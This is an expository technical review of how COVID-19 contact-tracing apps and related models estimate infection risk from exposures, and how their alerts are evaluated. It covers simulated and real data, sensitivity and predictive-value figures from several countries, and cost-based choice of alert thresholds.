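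Even a good estimate of background risk fails when hidden exposures tend to accompany recorded ones. For example, two colleagues might share an office all week, but one of them turns Bluetooth on only for Tuesday's lunch. The risk from their unrecorded contact is much higher than the local average, and the fitted model will attribute it to the lunch. This is partly useful for prediction, because a recorded lunch is a sign of further contact, but it overstates the risk of the lunch itself. An app that applies the estimate to strangers in a restaurant will therefore overestimate their risk.

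Untested infections cause an error in the other direction. If one infection in three is reported, regardless of the exposure, the estimated risk per unit of score is about a third of its true value, but the ranking of contacts hardly changes. The ranking becomes less accurate when some kinds of contact lead to more testing than others. For example, people who live with a case may test more readily than people who sat near one on a train, which would make household contact look more dangerous than it is.

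Epidemiologists can also use a rule to assign each infection to an exposure before fitting a model. Moore, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors for COVID-19 transmission in England*, did this with the national contact-tracing records from May 2020 to February 2022. When a contact later became a case, an algorithm used the incubation period, the setting and the date to decide whether to link the two. Of 550,000 sampled contact episodes, 8.7% led to a secondary case, and living with the case multiplied the adjusted odds of transmission by 2.6. Ordinary regression works here because each episode has its own label. But someone who caught the virus elsewhere at about the right time is still labelled as infected by the recorded exposure, and the regression cannot correct that error.

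### Learning the app's weights from simulated exposures

Murphy and colleagues tested how well the bag method can recover the settings of a Google and Apple app. They simulated all their data, which let them control how much information was missing. For each exposure, their program draws a distance, a duration and the timing of the index case's symptoms, computes the true infection probability with the exponential formula, and uses it to randomly determine whether the exposure causes infection. It then produces the less detailed record a phone would hold, with a noisy attenuation reading and one of the three infectiousness levels. Each simulated user has a bag of exposures and counts as infected if any of them causes infection. The learning program receives only the phone-style records and one label per user.

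The model has ten parameters to fit: four weights for the signal buckets, three boundaries between the buckets, two weights for the standard and high infectiousness levels, and μ, the infection risk per unit of score. The data cannot determine all of them separately, because doubling all four bucket weights and halving μ leaves every predicted probability unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to compare fits by their predictions than by their parameter values.

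The bucket boundaries are hard to train. Training measures how the error changes when a parameter moves slightly, but moving a boundary from 63 to 63.1 dB changes nothing unless a reading lies between the two, in which case the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to move the boundary. Murphy and colleagues used soft boundaries during training. A reading near a boundary belongs partly to both buckets, in shares that follow an S-shaped curve. With a moderately steep curve, a reading of 62 dB might belong 73% to the bucket below 63 dB and 27% to the one above. If those buckets have weights of 1.0 and 0.4, a minute at that reading counts as 0.84, and this value changes smoothly as the boundary moves. A steeper curve comes closer to the real app's sharp boundaries.

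They also required the risk to rise with closeness. Each bucket's weight equals the weight of the next bucket further out plus an amount that cannot be negative. Without this constraint, a small or noisy data set could produce a model in which a weak signal carries more risk than a strong one. The constraint adds outside knowledge that is correct on average, but it would not have helped on the Dublin tram, where attenuation fell again beyond three metres.

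To make the task harder, the researchers varied the maximum number of exposures in a bag from 4 to 32. They also hid between 5% and 80% of the exposures that had caused infections but kept the users' positive labels, so some users, like Dana, had a positive label but no record of the exposure that infected them.

Murphy and colleagues compared three sets of predictions by AUC. The simulator's true probabilities ranked users best, followed by the learned model and then the hand-set weights of the Swiss app. Hiding more of the infecting exposures made the parameters harder to estimate, but the learned model still did better than what they call a strong manual baseline.

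Even a model that gave every contact their true probability of infection would have an AUC well below 1, because infection is partly luck. If half of all contacts have a 2% risk and the other half have a 6% risk, a model that assigns everyone the correct risk reaches an AUC of only 0.63, since most people in the riskier half escape infection and some in the safer half do not. An AUC that looks poor can therefore be close to the best possible for that group of contacts.

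In another test, the fitted model and the simulator used different dose-response curves, which convert a score into a probability. Real agencies would always face such a mismatch because nobody knows the true curve. The mismatch also made the parameters harder to estimate, but learning the weights still worked better than setting them by hand. Refitting let the model adapt when the simulated disease changed, as it might with a new variant or a vaccine. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a deployed model would have to keep learning.

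The learned model's win over the Swiss weights is less impressive because the model was trained on data from the same simulator that later tested it, while experts chose the Swiss weights for real phones and a real epidemic. The experiments do show that an app's settings can be learned from one label per person, and that the method's performance declines gradually when many infecting exposures are missing. The method needs each person's exposures linked to that person's outcome. According to Murphy and colleagues, health authorities were already collecting exposure and outcome data in 2021, but in an aggregated form that protected privacy.

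### Measured signals with assumed infections

Sattler, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Risk estimation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission from bluetooth low energy measurements*, had the opposite mixture, with real Bluetooth signals and no infections. They recorded signals between the phones of 48 participants, whom Murphy and colleagues describe as soldiers, and knew the true distance between each pair over time. They used a formula to convert the distances into a risk for each moment, then added up these risks over the contact to get its infection risk score. They counted a contact as high-risk if its score exceeded that of a 15-minute contact at two metres.

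The model was a simple linear regression on three numbers for each contact: the average signal strength, the strongest signal, and the number of Bluetooth messages received. On 392 contacts kept out of training, its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the scores computed from true distances. The AUC was above 0.9 for every risk formula the team tried and reached 0.96 for the one in which risk falls steadily with distance. It was slightly lower for formulas that treat everything beyond a certain distance as almost harmless, because the model must then place people on the correct side of that distance. A repeat with data from another day gave very similar results.

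These figures are far better than those from the Dublin tram, and contact duration may explain part of the difference. Longer contacts produce more received messages, so when durations vary, the regression can do well without judging distance accurately. Every session on the tram lasted 15 minutes, so the regression could not use differences in duration there.

The AUC of 0.96 is also not comparable to the 0.73 from the NHS data. Sattler and colleagues tested whether Bluetooth can reproduce a rule about distance and time that they wrote themselves. Every contact had a known label, because the label came from a measured distance and a formula. The NHS figure is for predicting infections.

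Sattler and colleagues saw this as temporary. Once apps were in use and people agreed to donate their data, they expected to have a large record of signals with true infection outcomes. They planned to choose the risk formula and threshold that best predicted those outcomes. That plan requires an outcome for each signal record. Real apps instead supplied outcomes for each person, and an unknown share of infecting contacts was missing. Murphy and colleagues studied the fitting problem this creates.

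### A neural network trained on a simulated epidemic

A simulated epidemic supplies the missing labels, because the program records who infected whom and on which day. Proactive contact tracing, an approach from 2020, uses these records to train a neural network that runs on each user's phone. The network uses symptoms the user reports, existing medical conditions, Bluetooth encounters and risk messages from other phones to estimate how infectious the user was on each of the past 14 days (Diallo and Hecking, 2025, *Network-based proactive contact tracing*). The phone rounds the estimates into a few levels and sends them anonymously to recent contacts.

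A user with a cough and two risky encounters can trigger a warning before anyone has taken a test. Ordinary app tracing (binary contact tracing) can send warnings only after a positive result.

The network is a set transformer, a design that accepts any number of inputs in any order, so it can take in a whole bag of encounters at once. It learns from examples how to combine exposures, without a separate formula. Its developers trained it in advance on output from COVIsim, which simulates individual people moving about, meeting, falling ill and taking tests. The phone only runs the finished network, which is small enough for older phones.

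A network trained on a single simulated epidemic might have worked only for that epidemic, so the developers varied the simulator's settings from run to run, including the share of people with the app, how much people moved about, and how reliably they reported symptoms. A network that performs well across the whole range is less likely to depend on one setting being right. However, more runs will not help if real people transmit the virus in ways that no setting reproduces.

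The messages between phones create a further problem, because one phone's predictions are another phone's inputs. To generate training data, the simulator needs a network that produces the messages, but that network does not exist until the training is done. The developers broke the circle in stages:

1. They ran the simulator with stand-in messages, made by adding noise to each simulated person's true infectiousness.
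2. They trained a network on the resulting records.
3. They ran the simulator again with that network producing the messages, and collected new records.
4. They trained again on the new records and repeated the process.

Each repetition changes the data, because a better network changes what users do and therefore who gets infected, and the errors in its messages differ from those in the stand-ins. A network trained only on the first batch would receive inputs in use that were absent from its training data. The data would also change in a real deployment whenever the agency replaced the network, and for a while phones running the old and new versions would exchange messages.

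Risk estimates can also become too high when phones pass messages back and forth. If Ben's phone warns Carla's and Carla's phone then sends a raised risk back, Ben's estimate may rise because of his own earlier warning. *Test allocation based on risk of infection*, published in April 2025, identifies this fault in earlier methods that exchange average risks at every step without tracking the path the risk has taken. Its method uses an explicit formula to compute risk forward from known cases, as far as contacts of contacts. This avoids the feedback and requires no training, but someone must supply the transmission probabilities.

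In the simulator, proactive tracing controlled the epidemic better than binary tracing at the same average mobility. Mobility has to be equal for a fair comparison because any app can reduce infections by sending more people home. The result supports the idea that symptoms and graded warnings contain useful information that binary tracing discards. It does not show how large the benefit would be outside the simulator, which supplied both the training examples and the test.

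Later versions moved away from learning. One replaced the neural network with hand-written rules that produce four risk levels and that a health authority can inspect. Diallo and Hecking go further and do not predict who is infected. Their method scores people by their number of recent contacts and advises those above a threshold to cut contacts. The threshold changes with the state of the epidemic. In simulations, the method removed about 20% of contacts and lowered the peak by about 40%. The contact networks had between 92 and 2,058 people, and the simulated epidemics were severe, with at least half the population infectious at the peak without the intervention. The method avoids the attribution problem because it has no infection labels to fit, but it treats a busy person who has met nobody infected as high risk.

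### Models fitted to real test results

Little work since 2025 has trained such models on real outcomes. Even the US-UK prize challenge on predicting individual infection risk in a pandemic used synthetic data, according to a 2023 paper cited in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025). The main exception with phone exposures is older work by Ferretti and colleagues, who fitted classifiers to NHS app records.

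*Personalized risk score prediction and testing policy adaptations* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant recent study, uses manual contact-tracing records of 827 index cases and their 14,814 close contacts in a province in eastern China from January to July 2020. Field workers recorded each contact's age and gender, the type and length of exposure, and any test result. But 5,946 contacts (about 40%) never took a test, mainly because kits were scarce early in the pandemic.

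Wu and colleagues used a graph convolutional network, a neural network that runs on a map of who met whom. Each layer replaces a person's data with a mixture of their own and their contacts', giving more weight to longer contacts. Two layers also bring in data from the contacts of those contacts. Untested people stay on the map and pass information along, but the cross-entropy error includes only people with a test result. This is more careful than the treatment of app data, in which a person who reports nothing counts as uninfected. The labels are still biased toward people who became visibly ill, because tests went to contacts who developed respiratory symptoms or whom a physician suspected of infection.

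Over 30 random splits of the data into training and test sets, the average AUC was 0.84 (range 0.80 to 0.88) for the graph network, 0.82 (range 0.78 to 0.86) for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.73 for logistic regression. The first two ranges overlap heavily, and the random forest achieved most of the graph network's gain over logistic regression. The paper's discussion calls the result "84% accuracy", but an AUC of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of contacts were classified correctly.

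Dividing contacts at random can inflate test performance, since contacts of the same index case can land in both the training set and the test set. The researchers therefore also divided the contacts by quarantine date, training on those up to 4 February, tuning on the following days and testing on contacts from 10 February to late July. The graph network still performed best under this division.

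This success may not carry over to phones. The map has 15,246 links for 14,814 contacts, so most contacts have a single recorded exposure and there is rarely any doubt about which one caused the infection. The tracers had in effect decided this when they filled in the form. A phone that detects contacts all day in a city records many weak exposures per person, with no field worker to say which ones mattered. The Chinese data also include infections from unrecorded sources, which the network attributes to the recorded case.

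Hospital records of where patients stayed can show contacts more completely than a phone's list of encounters. *AI modeling for outbreak prediction* (April 2025) trained a graph network on past patient records to identify the patients most likely to test positive within three days for vancomycin-resistant enterococcus, a gut bacterium that resists an important antibiotic. The test results were real, but screening was unsystematic, so some carriers may never have had a positive test for the model to learn from. The model was run on historical data and had not yet guided any screening.

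## Measuring missed detections and false positives in use

Counting a classifier's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in use requires a record of every contact the app scored, including those it never alerted, and an infection result for each contact that does not depend on whether they got an alert. None of the COVID-19 app evaluations below had both. An agency that knows only how many alerts went out and how many recipients later reported a positive test can make a low estimate of the positive predictive value. It cannot calculate sensitivity or the false positive rate, because these also depend on the people who got no alert.

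### Linking exposures to test results without identifiers

Ferretti and colleagues analysed 23 million hours of exposure among the 7 million contacts the NHS app alerted from April 2021 to February 2022. The app gave its users no identifier, so the researchers first had to work out which records belonged to the same person.

When a contact got an alert, their phone sent the central server one packet of data for each exposure window above the notification threshold. The packet held the window's date, duration and proximity, and whether the index case's infectiousness was standard or high. It also held the user's phone model, operating system version, postcode district (about 20,000 people on average) and local authority. If the user reported a positive test after the alert and within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same packets again with a marker for the positive test.

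About half of the contacts had more than one window above the threshold. Three packets sent on the same day, from the same district, by the same model of phone with the same software could therefore come from one person with three windows or three people with one each. To tell these cases apart, the researchers used a separate packet that every phone sent each midnight, which held the same four facts and showed whether the user had received an alert that day. If only one phone of that description had received an alert, all three packets came from it. If two had, the researchers discarded the packets of both.

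This procedure kept 60% of the packets and did not discard the rest at random. Clashes happen most on days with many alerts, in districts with many users and among owners of popular phones, so the remaining contacts probably over-represent weeks with fewer alerts and less common phones.

The data also lack every window below the threshold, even for people who got an alert. Someone who spent a day in the same flat as an index case might have had ten windows above the threshold and twenty below it. The server would then have received records of at most five of the 15 hours of exposure, so the estimated risk per recorded hour is higher than the risk per hour spent near a case.

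### How well the NHS scores predicted reported infections

The app decided whether to alert contacts based on the score of their riskiest exposure window. In every season and wave, the share of contacts who reported a positive test rose with this score. But the total score over all windows and the total duration of exposure separated infected from uninfected contacts better. Ferretti and colleagues found that the share reporting an infection rose by 1.1 percentage points per hour for only the first few hours, then more slowly over several days of exposure.

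They also checked whether the score was calibrated. They divided the scores into eight ranges and estimated a separate transmission probability for each, using the rule for combining several exposures, without assuming that risk rises in proportion to the score. The eight estimates still fell almost exactly on a straight line through zero, with the slope of 0.3% per unit used in the worked scores. A window that scored 8 carried about four times the risk of one that scored 2. This slope is also consistent with the slope of 1.1% per hour. Together they imply about 3.7 units an hour, or 1.8 per half-hour window, which is close to the score of two strangers sitting two metres apart for that long.

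This is better than the Bluetooth tests on trams and buses would suggest, probably mainly because the result is averaged over millions of contacts. The result establishes only relative risk. If there were two or three infections for every reported one, the true figure would be 0.6% to 0.9% per unit.

An average can also hide errors in particular groups. Low-scoring exposures led to infection more often at weekends than on weekdays, and apparently less often in London and other conurbations than in towns and the countryside. These differences may reflect conditions the app didn't record, such as whether people met in a home or an office. A formula fitted to the whole country would therefore somewhat underestimate the probability of infection from a weekend contact in a village and overestimate it for a weekday contact in London.

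The researchers tested how well the data could rank contacts using logistic regression and two versions of gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The inputs included the number of windows in each score range, the date, the region, the day of the week and the longest exposure in a day. None of these models did much better than duration and background risk alone, which had an AUC of 0.73. When very different models perform about equally well, the limit is usually the information in the records, and these records held nothing about ventilation, masks or immunity.

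Background risk was the only addition that significantly improved the ranking, but this does not mean the model measures exposure better. Suppose two contacts each spend an hour near a case, one in a town with few infections and one in a town with many. A model that includes the local infection level will rank the second contact higher and will usually be right about who tests positive, even though it has no more information about either exposure. The higher ranking helps decide who needs a test, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the app measures exposure well should also report the AUC without background risk.

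### Contacts below the threshold

Phones sent no data about contacts who stayed below the threshold, so Ferretti and colleagues could not count the infected contacts whom the app did not alert. To show how much depends on that missing group, the table combines the actual 7 million alerts and 240,000 positive tests with three invented sets of figures for the contacts below the threshold.

| Invented number of contacts below the threshold | Invented share reporting a positive test | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
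|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.5% | 71% | 25% |
| 20 million | 1.0% | 55% | 26% |
| 50 million | 0.5% | 49% | 12% |

The positive predictive value is 3.4% in every row, and the NHS data are equally consistent with all three.

The missing contacts also affect the AUC. In the earlier example of a group split evenly between a 2% and a 6% risk, a model that gave every contact's exact risk had an AUC of 0.63. Doubling the group by adding contacts with a 0.5% risk raises the same model's AUC to 0.76, because the new contacts are easy to rank. The AUC of 0.73 from the NHS data, which cover only alerted contacts, therefore can't serve as a benchmark for a model tested on all contacts.

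A small random sample would have filled much of this gap. If 1% of phones with a contact below the threshold had sent the same packets, the sample for the first row of the table would have included 200,000 contacts and about 1,000 positive tests, enough to estimate the missing count to within about 6%. Users would have had to accept that their phones sometimes sent exposure data when they had received no alert.

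Alerts also prompt people to test, and sampling would not correct for this. Suppose that half of infected people report a positive test if they got an alert, but only a quarter do if they didn't. In the first row, there would then be 480,000 infected contacts above the threshold and 400,000 below it, so the real sensitivity would be 55%, while the sensitivity calculated from reported tests would be 71%. Unequal testing makes the app look better than it is because it undercounts missed detections more than correct alerts. It also distorts a model retrained on the reported results. Testing a random group of contacts, whether or not they got an alert, would correct this.

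### The share of alerted users who test positive

The 3.4% is a lower bound on the positive predictive value because some infections go unreported. Evaluators of the app in Washington State had the same problem. They divided the number of users who reported a positive test after an alert by the number who saw an alert. According to *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, leaving out unreported infections biases the estimate of cases averted downward.

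Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) reported a higher figure in an earlier NHS study, *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*. Using data from December 2020 and January 2021, they estimated that 6.0% of alerted users went on to report a positive test. They had only daily totals and could not link a person's alert to that person's later test, so they predicted the number of positive tests each day from the alerts on earlier days and the usual delay between the two.

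Suppose 10,000 people get an alert on Monday and 20,000 on Tuesday. Among those who will eventually test positive, 20% do so three days after the alert and 15% four days after it. If every alerted person were infected, they would produce 10,000 × 0.15 + 20,000 × 0.20 = 5,500 positive tests on Friday. If the actual number is 330, the share infected is 330 ÷ 5,500, or 6%. Wymant and colleagues chose the share that best fitted all the days together, using only iPhones because the Android counts were unstable. The confidence interval was narrow, from 5.96% to 6.09%, but it reflected only random variation in the counts. Changing the assumptions moved the estimate between about 5% and 7%.

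The fall from 6.0% to 3.4% does not show that the app got worse. The earlier figure comes from a severe winter wave, before most people had a vaccine, when more contacts of every kind were infected. It also counts positive tests over a longer period, including those reported during quarantine or in the two weeks after it. Reporting habits may have changed as well. The published figures do not separate these effects.

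Comparing alerted people with people who got no alert during the same weeks removes part of this difficulty, because the background level of infection is the same for both groups. Masel, Petrie and colleagues write in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* that people alerted by the NHS app were between 2 and 20 times more likely to report a positive test. Some of that ratio comes from alerts prompting people to get tested.

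Comparisons with human tracers also depend on which contacts each method reaches. Wymant and colleagues compare their 6.0% with 6.9% for close contacts whom tracers reached in the same winter, and the two figures are similar. The gap was wider in Singapore, where Chow and colleagues report that 12.5% of contacts whom tracers had identified with the help of TraceTogether and ordered into quarantine tested positive, against 3.6% of those who received an automatic warning. The tracers presumably reserved quarantine for the closest contacts, so the same Bluetooth records can produce different predictive values depending on whether a tracer or the app makes the final selection.

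The Leuven study allows a more direct test of whether an alert adds information, because it recorded both app alerts and contact tracers' notifications for each student. Among students whom tracers had already named as close contacts, Geenen and colleagues found no significant difference in infection risk between those who also got an app alert and those who did not. Among students with symptoms, studied over a longer period, those who got an alert had 1.34 times the risk of those who did not. The alerts therefore gave some information about infection but added little to a tracer's judgement.

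### Evaluations that checked closeness instead

The best-known figures for missed detections come from studies of whether contacts were really close, and most of the people in those studies had no infection result.

Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia*, followed 619 confirmed cases between May and November 2020. Only 137 of them used the contact-tracing app COVIDSafe. Public health staff opened the app data of 92 users, and the app had recorded no contacts for 60 of them. It suggested 205 contacts for the other 32, and staff accepted 39% of these. The rejected suggestions included neighbours in blocks of flats, office workers in adjacent rooms, customers of neighbouring restaurants and people in separate cars at drive-through test sites.

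The sensitivity of 15% is less certain. The app found 35 of an estimated 236 contacts that it should have found. Nobody had systematically recorded whether the contacts the app missed were using it, so the researchers assumed that contacts used it as often as cases did. A June 2020 survey found that 44% of Australian adults had downloaded the app, twice the 22% of cases who used it. If contacts had used it at twice the assumed rate, the sensitivity would fall to about 7%.

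COVIDSafe also found 17 close contacts whom tracers had missed, and none of them became a case. This is weak evidence either way, because if each had a 5% chance of infection, the chance of no infections among the 17 would be 42%.

An early test of Singapore's TraceTogether gave a still lower figure. In *Performance of Digital Contact Tracing Tools for COVID-19 Response in Singapore* (2020), Huang, Guo and colleagues asked 18 doctors at a COVID-19 screening centre to run the app for ten days and to urge their patients to use it too. Everyone at the centre also wore a wrist tag that recorded who came near whom. Of the 826 contacts that either system detected, the tags found 95.3% and the app 6.5%. Seven of the ten doctors with iPhones recorded no patients on the app.

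The researchers then compared one day's detections with medical records. The participating doctors had treated 32 of the 156 patients seen that day. The tags detected 31 of the 32, and the app detected none. The app's specificity was 98.4%, but this doesn't show that it worked well, because an app that never detects anyone has a specificity of 100%. Huang and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity partly to how few patients switched the app on. Their sensitivity figure therefore reflects both low uptake and poor detection, while the Australian estimate tries to include only people who had the app.

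Ballouz, Menges and colleagues questioned pairs of cases and contacts whom human tracers had identified in the canton of Zurich, Switzerland (*Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade*). In 135 pairs, both people said they used the SwissCovid app and the case said they had entered the code, so the contact should have received an alert. Only 79 of the 135 contacts (58.5%) did. The share was lowest for exposures at work, at 4 of 15. Some of the missing alerts may not be classifier errors, because a case may have installed the app only after the encounter or claimed to have entered a code when they hadn't. Tracers may also have listed colleagues who never came close enough for long enough to meet the app's rule.

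This study includes a few of the observations missing from the NHS data. Among contacts who should have received an alert but did not, 47 took a test and three were infected. Three cases are too few to estimate sensitivity, but they confirm that some of the people the app missed were infected.

| App | What counted as a true contact | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS COVID-19, 2021–22 | User reported a positive test | Unknown | At least 3.4% |
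| COVIDSafe, New South Wales | Tracers judged it a close contact | 15% | 39% |
| TraceTogether, 18 doctors | Doctor had treated the patient | 0 of 32 | 0 of 2 |
| SwissCovid, Zurich | Tracers had listed the contact | 58.5% | Not measured |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the apps, because some are for closeness and others for infection. If 5% of genuine close contacts catch the virus and nobody else does, a positive predictive value of 39% for closeness corresponds to 2% for infection, which is lower than the NHS figure. Sensitivity is usually higher for infection than for closeness. In the NHS data, the median exposure lasted 40 minutes, but the median exposure that led to a transmission lasted six hours. An app could therefore miss most brief contacts, and have low sensitivity when checked against tracers' lists, while still alerting most of the people who were infected.

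The positive predictive value of an alert can depend heavily on which contacts count as true positives. New Zealand's app asked users to scan a QR code at the entrance to shops and other venues and alerted them if a case had been there at the same time. In *Population and contact tracer uptake of New Zealand’s QR-code-based digital contact tracing*, Chambers, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 164 alerts per venue, while a typical case had about four close contacts. They estimated a positive predictive value near zero for close contacts and near 100% for casual ones. The value for casual contacts was near 100% by definition, since anyone exposed to the case who was not a close contact counted as a casual one.

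### Misses before the classifier runs

Masel and colleagues list six conditions for an alert to prevent a transmission. The infected person must have the app, and so must the contact. The app must rate the exposure as risky, the infected person must test positive in time, the notification must go out quickly, and the contact must then change their behaviour. If each condition is met 80% of the time, independently of the others, the system averts 0.8⁶, or 26%, of transmissions. At 40% per condition, it averts 0.4%.

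The classifier is responsible for only one of the six steps. Raising that step from 80% to 100%, with the others unchanged, would increase the share averted from 26% to 33%. Treating the steps as independent is an approximation that slightly underestimates the share averted, because people who use the app tend to know others who use it.

Geenen and colleagues measured four of the steps among students in Leuven:

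| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Infected student used the app | 46% |
| Infected student released the notifications | 49% |
| Contact used the app | 45% |
| Contact received the alert | 43% |

Multiplying the rates for each step gives 4.3%, the share of exposed contacts who got an alert. Only the last step depends on how well the app detects and scores exposures, and its 43% rate comes from 17 of 40 contacts, with a confidence interval from 27% to 59%. Even with perfect detection, only about 10% of exposed contacts would have got an alert. The app's sensitivity can be correctly given as 43% or 4.3%, depending on which contacts are counted.

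In late 2020, about 28% of the population regularly used the NHS app, and 72% of users who tested positive agreed to notify their contacts. If users and non-users mixed at random, at most 5.6% of exposures to a confirmed case could have led to an alert, even before risk scoring ruled any out.

A correct alert can also come too late. In Zurich, 61 of the 79 alerts arrived after a human tracer had already made contact. Of the 34 people who got one of these late alerts about an exposure outside their home, 27 did nothing further because they were already in quarantine. Household contacts also usually know about the infection before the app alerts them. Ferretti and colleagues classed anyone exposed for at least eight hours in one day as a household contact, and this group made up 6% of contacts but 41% of transmissions. Many of the app's true positives therefore went to people who had probably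 already learned of the infection at home, so counting them all overstates what the alerts achieved.

### A hospital model with scheduled tests

Testing hospital patients on a schedule removes much of the uncertainty about labels. A large London hospital group screened inpatients between days three and five of their stay, on day seven, and weekly after that. Researchers used its records from April 2020 to April 2021 to predict which patients would test positive for COVID-19 within the next seven days. The analysis covered 21,818 patients who stayed at least three days, of whom 465 (2.1%) had a first positive test on or after the third day.

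The model, another form of gradient boosting, used information about the patient, such as age and medical specialty, and about the hospital as a whole, such as the number of current COVID-19 cases. It also used a network of patients who had shared a room, ward or building over the previous 14 days. The researchers used this network to compute measures such as how many infectious patients each person had met directly and how many links away the other cases were.

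On patients kept out of training, the AUC was 0.89 with all the information, 0.88 with the network alone, 0.82 with the hospital-wide data alone and 0.64 with the patient data alone. The level of COVID-19 in the hospital, the direct contacts with infectious patients and the distance to other cases in the network were together enough for an AUC of 0.85. As with the NHS app, a few measures of exposure and local infection provided most of the predictive power.

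The gap between 0.89 and the NHS app's 0.73 is weak evidence of which model is better, partly because the hospital data included patients with no known exposure, who are easy to rank as low risk. The researchers also counted a patient as infectious from 14 days before their first positive test. A hospital using the model live would not yet know which patients would later test positive, so its results could be worse.

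Performance fell when there were few infections to predict. From April to August 2021, when the London hospitals had only 93, hospital-wide data alone gave an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Adding the network raised it to 0.68, with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 22%. If 0.5% of patients were infected in a given week, those rates would produce about 63 false alarms for every infected patient found.

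### What to report

Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, found only two studies that measured the effectiveness of national contact-tracing apps in the Western Pacific, the COVIDSafe evaluation and the test with 18 doctors. They recommend that governments work out how to evaluate an app before they launch it. Masel and colleagues argue that an app should have collected exposures and later infections together from the start, since such data would have informed the risk settings better than any experiment on Bluetooth and distance. An evaluation that others can check would give:

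- the standard for a correct alert (closeness, a reported test or a scheduled test) and who applied it;
- the number of contacts scored below the threshold, or an estimate from a random sample of them;
- the share of alerted and unalerted contacts who took a test, given separately;
- sensitivity twice, once among contacts the app recorded and once among all exposed people;
- the positive predictive value next to the infection rate among users without an alert in the same weeks;
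- predicted and observed risk side by side, for each range of scores and for different places and settings;
- the AUC with and without background risk, and the group of contacts behind it;
- the number of correct alerts that reached people who did not already know about their exposure.

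## Choosing when to alert

A classifier's infection probabilities lead to decisions only once the agency has chosen a notification threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive, such as an unnecessary quarantine. Let C_fn be the cost of a missed detection, meaning the harm that an alert would have prevented. For a contact with infection probability p, sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and sending none has an expected cost of p × C_fn. The alert is the cheaper choice when p × C_fn is larger than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to

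p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If an agency judges a miss to be 20 times as bad as a needless quarantine, the risk threshold for quarantine is 1/21, or 4.8%. Out of 21 contacts at that risk, 20 are uninfected on average, and quarantining them does as much harm as missing the one who is infected. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the agency does not have to put a separate value on either.

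The alert threshold depends on the burden of quarantine relative to the harm an alert prevents. An alert that arrives after the contact has passed on the virus prevents less harm but imposes the same quarantine, so late alerts need a higher threshold. If half of recipients ignore the advice, and infected and uninfected people are equally likely to do so, the burden and the harm prevented both halve and the threshold stays the same.

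Any threshold also implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a needless quarantine, even if the agency never chose one. The NHS app's threshold score of 1.11 corresponds to a 0.33% probability of a reported infection, or about 0.7% to 1.0% if there were two or three infections for each reported one. Ignoring background risk, quarantine at 0.7% to 1.0% is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 100 to 150 times as bad as a needless quarantine. The NHS set its threshold to match the rule of two metres for 15 minutes, adjusted for infectiousness, rather than deriving it from such a ratio.

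*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that the formula assumes calibrated probabilities. For the ovarian tumour model that underestimated risk, Van Calster and colleagues counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, which gives a threshold of 10%. The cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors in their data was 6%, as expected when predicted risks are too low.

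### Comparing models when people disagree about the costs

Decision-curve analysis compares models across a range of cost ratios, so people who disagree about the ratio can still use the result. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it by analogy with an importer's profit. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure in a foreign currency, and the threshold t sets the exchange rate:

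net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) ÷ number of contacts

The table applies this to the illustrative classifier, which has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, when a miss counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Net benefit per 100,000 contacts | 1% infected | 3% infected | 10% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert according to the classifier | −190 | 1,430 | 7,100 |
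| Alert every contact | −3,950 | −1,850 | 5,500 |
| Alert nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 1,430 is equivalent to finding 1,430 infected contacts with no false alarms. When 1% of contacts are infected, using the same classifier does more harm than alerting nobody, even though its sensitivity and AUC are unchanged.

In the 3% column, the classifier is the best of the three options if a miss is between about 8 and 129 times as bad as a false alarm, which means a threshold between 0.8% and 11%. These limits match the infection probabilities of the two groups, 0.8% for contacts without an alert and 11% for contacts with one. If the agency's threshold is above 11%, even contacts with an alert are not risky enough to quarantine, and if it is below 0.8%, even contacts without an alert are risky enough.

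A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. For the ovarian tumour model, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, people can agree to use it even if they disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. If the curves cross, the better model depends on that weighting.

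An agency still has to make this choice if it maximises a statistical measure. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it cannot be used to choose one, and Van Calster and colleagues write that no AUC value is high enough to make a model useful in itself. F1, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, can be used to choose a threshold, but the result is often wrong. Suppose 80,000 contacts have a 1% risk, 15,000 have a 6% risk and 5,000 have a 26% risk. F1 is 0.33 if only the riskiest 5,000 get an alert and 0.19 if the 6% group does too, so an agency maximising F1 would leave out the 6% group. But if missing an infection is 20 times as bad as sending a false alert, alerting both groups has the higher net benefit, at 1,310 per 100,000 against 1,115. F1 does not include the harm from each type of error or count the people who correctly get no alert.

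The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Maximising it amounts to setting the threshold at the infection rate, which implicitly treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm when 1% of contacts are infected and nine times as bad when 10% are.

### Where the cost ratio could come from

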